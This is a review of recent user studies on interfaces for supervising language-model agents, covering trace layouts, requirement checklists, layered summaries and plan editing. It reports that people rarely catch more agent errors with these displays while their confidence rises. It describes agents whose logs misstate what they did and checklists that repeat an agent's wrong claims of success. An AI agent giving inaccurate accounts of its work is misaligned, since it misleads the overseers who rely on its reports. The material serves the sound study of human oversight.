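Researchers have begun to test interfaces for supervising language-model agents, usually by comparing a plain record of an agent's run with a better-organised one. People find information faster with the newer displays and feel more confident in their judgements, but in the clearest test of error detection, they did not catch more of the agent's mistakes.

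### Errors that people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The agent ran inside Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots of the browser. Most of this information is SAT Level 1, and the reasons given for actions add some Level 2. Users can also edit the plan, take over the browser and refuse irreversible actions.

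In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

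The aquarium errors came from small decisions in the middle of a run. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents have separate prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three new items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the log.

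Participants didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

Finding out what went wrong also takes time. While designing their system for repeated web tasks, Liu and colleagues gave six daily users of language models the screen recordings of three failed runs. The participants took about 15 minutes on average to find the problems and about another 15 to give the agent guidance. They knew from the start that every run had failed, which a supervisor normally wouldn't know.

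People also miss errors in short tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed some automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it introduced a silent defect, so the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

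Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

### Replacing the record with a summary

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A "citation" version described the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the answer's requirements, ticked those the agent had met, and added the assumptions it had made. In SAT terms, the flowchart mostly showed Level 1 and the specification mostly Level 2. The researchers wrote all three by hand, and the original trace stayed available.

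Participants decided whether each answer was correct. For some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as the right verdict.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements (9 out of 23 against 15 out of 23). The two displays also had different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

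The participants' reasons are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and one liked the specification because only that version showed what the agent had failed to find. But some felt lost without a narrative of the run, and they went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

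The third study tested a redesign that built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original trace and four with the redesign. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

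| | Original trace | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |

With the redesign, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting two correct answers. They found errors faster but didn't find more of them.

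The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.6 against 5.1), a useful doubt because it can prompt someone to look again. With the redesign, the two groups were about equally confident.

This finding is based on only 11 wrong acceptances with each display. The confidence interval for the increase barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats the 11 judgements as independent, although some may have come from the same person.

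The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers based the marks on the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met it. A product that builds its checklist from an agent's reports would make the same mistake. One participant complained that the display showed no degrees of confidence and just seemed 100% sure.

The test may also understate the value of the redesign. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which the researchers think may have evened out the scores.

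### Finding your way around a long run

Better layouts help most clearly when people only have to look something up. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, an interface for agents that run for hours. It visually separates reasoning, tool requests and results, draws a timeline of the run and previews the files the agent produced. Eight people each examined two runs of an open-source agent, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's own dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run.

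With AgentGUI, participants took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%, although one score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about the agent's output files (74 seconds) and how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds).

Both interfaces offered the same categories of information, and participants knew from the quiz where to look. The result is therefore good evidence about layout, within SAT Level 1. The questions covered what the agent had done but not how well, so someone could correctly report how long the agent spent training a model without noticing that it had trained the wrong one.

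In *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), twelve developers diagnosed failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. Each developer had 20 minutes to diagnose one run from a chronological log and 20 minutes to diagnose another from layered summaries, which lead from the overall plan down to single log entries.

The developers reported an average of 3.7 failures with the summaries and 2.3 with the log. Their confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 5, and their NASA-TLX workload ratings fell. The summaries helped most with impractical plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see in a log because a plan and the action it calls for may be far apart.

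DiLLS also includes some SAT Level 2 information, because it asks the agents for details missing from the log, such as how they judge their own progress. One developer saw that the agents counted a step as progress although it had achieved no more than the previous plan. She investigated and concluded that they were not taking all their earlier results into account. With only a list of actions, she might not have known what to investigate.

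Sheng and colleagues had no agreed list of the real failures, so they counted the failures people reported, whether or not they were genuine. They point out that people agreed with each other more when they used the summaries. All three people who examined a case named 58% of its reported failures with the summaries, compared with 20% with the log. The summaries may have helped people identify the real failures, but agreement would also rise if a summary marked the wrong step as failed and all three readers followed it. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that writes the summaries can make errors.

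### Confidence as a sign of good oversight

The 36-person coding study suggests that several of these researchers are wrong to treat higher confidence as a benefit. After each task, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left a silent defect in place, they answered 4 or 5.

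Average confidence was nearly the same whether people had fixed the defect (4.30 in the first round of tasks and 4.22 in the second) or not (4.12 and 3.94). Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first-round solutions had performed. People then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence hardly changed. The improvement may be due to the feedback or to practice, since every participant had both.

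Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work worked better. Their ratings averaged 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not generally check more.

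People also behaved differently when they fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on those tasks, against 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Software that judged a supervisor's diligence by clicks and keystrokes would therefore rate people as less diligent when they fixed the defect. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably show whether someone had fixed or missed it.

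A visible failure seemed to make people check more carefully, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups had only 12 and six people, so this finding could easily be wrong. If it holds, scrutiny fades much faster than distrust did in the squad-robot study, where people who had seen a mistake stayed wary for some time.

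This study shows that confidence can be high and steady while performance varies widely. Every participant used the same interface, so the study can't show what a better display would do.

### Taking part while the agent works

Most of the displays so far help people check a finished run. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues argue that this is too late, because the agent's early decisions are no longer visible in the result. Their agent, PISTA, works in Excel and stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that later steps depend on. At each stop it explains the step and shows the formula and the cells it used. The user can ask questions, correct that step alone, or branch off and compare two versions.

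The design came from an eight-person study of an earlier prototype. Participants liked seeing the work in steps, but one complained that the agent didn't explain why it had picked one option over others, which is a request for SAT Level 2 information. Five were reluctant to correct a step because they couldn't tell what the correction would change later on. That is a request for Level 3 information, although they wanted a forecast of the effects of their own action.

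Sixteen people then used both PISTA and an equally capable baseline agent. Sabouri and colleagues report that with PISTA, people understood the task better, caught errors that a review at the end would have missed, and felt like co-owners of the result. PISTA gives people both more information and more control, so it is unclear from this comparison which of the two helped. The sense of co-ownership may also have a downside, since people can be slow to question work they regard as their own.

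*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user control on a much larger scale, with 248 participants. They used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, including a currency trade, a credit card payment, a flight booking and an alarm. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out. Depending on the condition, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action before it ran, do both, or do neither. The plans listed steps and details but no reasons or forecasts, so the study covers only SAT Level 1.

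The researchers measured calibrated trust case by case, which few of the older experiments did. They asked whether the person trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, yes or no, and compared the answer with an expert rating of the plan from 1 to 5:

calibrated = 1 if the person trusts a plan rated 5, or distrusts a plan rated below 5; otherwise 0

They scored trust in the execution the same way, based on whether the result was correct. Three of the six jobs started with a correct plan and three with a flawed one, so someone who trusted every unedited plan would be calibrated half the time.

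He and colleagues expected that editing plans and checking actions would make people's trust better calibrated, but it did not. Involvement did help people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, and the jobs then went better. But people still trusted plans that merely looked plausible, and involvement raised their cognitive load, lowered their confidence, and made the plan worse on some jobs. The last result is unsurprising, because editing cannot improve a plan that is already correct.

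Differences in the participants' work may explain why these findings seem to contradict Sabouri and colleagues. PISTA's users could check a formula against the cells it used, while someone reading "exchange the currency" in a plan had much less to check it against. Being able to see and change a plan may not help much if the plan gives no evidence that it is sound.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also examines when to involve people. (The lead author is Chaoran Chen, not the Jessie Chen who led the work on SAT.) According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, the choice of strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. That fits the coding study, where people who missed a defect had usually had ample opportunity to find it.

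*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, found that participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which many browser agents show side by side. The nuclear operators with extra displays may have had the same problem. Participants were also frustrated when the agent chose among several valid options without consulting them, although it did ask before sensitive actions such as placing an order.

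### Which SAT levels the studies touched

None of these researchers set out to test SAT. Sheng and colleagues, for example, took their three layers from activity theory, a psychological account of how people organise goals and actions. The last column of the table is therefore an approximate translation into SAT's terms.

| Study | Agent | People | What differed | SAT levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
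| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Browser agent | 12 | Trace alone, or trace with linked requirements and assumptions | More of Level 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Long-running research agent | 8 | Two layouts of the same kind of trace | Level 1 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Several cooperating agents | 12 | Log, or layered summaries | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Spreadsheet agent | 16 | Baseline agent, or explained and editable steps | Levels 1 and 2, plus control |
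| He and colleagues | Daily assistant | 248 | Whether people could edit the plan and check actions | Level 1, plus control |
| Liu and colleagues | Browser agent for repeated tasks | 9 | Two baseline methods, or an agent with page checks | Level 1 and part of Level 3 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Coding agent | 36 | The type of defect | Not varied |

None of the seven studies added one transparency level at a time, and none changed the kind of information while keeping the amount constant. Most changed the layout, links and wording together, so they separate the effects of the levels even less than the older experiments did.

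The displays gave users almost no Level 3 information. The closest example is the set of page checks that Liu and colleagues built from earlier runs, which let the user compare the expected page with the real one. Nine users completed tasks more often with this agent than with two baseline methods and needed to give it less guidance. They also found its failures easier to identify and understand. But the checks also made the agent itself more reliable, so part of the higher success rate was not due to what users saw. None of the displays showed users how likely the agent was to succeed, and the yellow question marks in the redesigned trace were about the closest any came to uncertainty information (U).

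### Where the older experiments agree and differ

The results for the redesigned trace look much like those for the Recommender, which advised people choosing between unmanned vehicles. In both cases, people with the fuller display accepted more right answers but did not reject more wrong ones. The rise in confidence with the redesigned trace also resembles the result of the ship experiment, where a sentence of explanation raised trust without improving decisions.

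The main contrast is with RoboLeader, the convoy adviser, where a short reason helped people reject wrong suggestions. The redesigned trace also gave reasons but had no such effect. This may be because RoboLeader's reason was a single claim that was easy to check. The browser agent's answer depended on several claims, and the fact that would reveal a mistake might be on a page the agent never opened.

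Another difference is that RoboLeader's reasons were accurate, whereas the ticks on the redesigned trace repeated the agent's claims, even when they were wrong.

Long traces slow people down, but their length doesn't fully explain why people miss defects. In the coding study, each task was a single function, and people still missed most of the silent defects.

Workload seems to have improved more than in the older experiments, but the comparisons are different. The Army's researchers started with a sparse display and added information. Zhao and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues started with a full log and organised it. Their lower workload ratings show that a good layout is easier to use than a raw log, but not that reasons and forecasts can be added without increasing workload. Workload rose when people had the extra work of editing plans and approving actions.

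The laboratory probably made people more watchful than they would be at work. Participants in the trace studies had one job, to decide whether an answer was correct, and half or more of the answers were wrong. Several said that they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. Experiments on finished traces also leave out the oversight that happens before and during a run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that much of the work happens then, when developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent and monitor it live.

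The samples are another reason for caution. The teams that built the new displays also tested them, on 8 to 16 people who were mostly technology workers, developers or other experienced users of language models. That is far fewer than the 73 participants Tatasciore and colleagues calculated they needed. The two larger studies, with 36 and 248 people, varied the defects and the user's control instead of the amount of explanation on the screen. In the third trace study, people judged only 24 wrong answers with each display. If the redesign had raised the detection rate from 54% to 70%, people would have been expected to catch about four more wrong answers, a difference that chance could easily have hidden.
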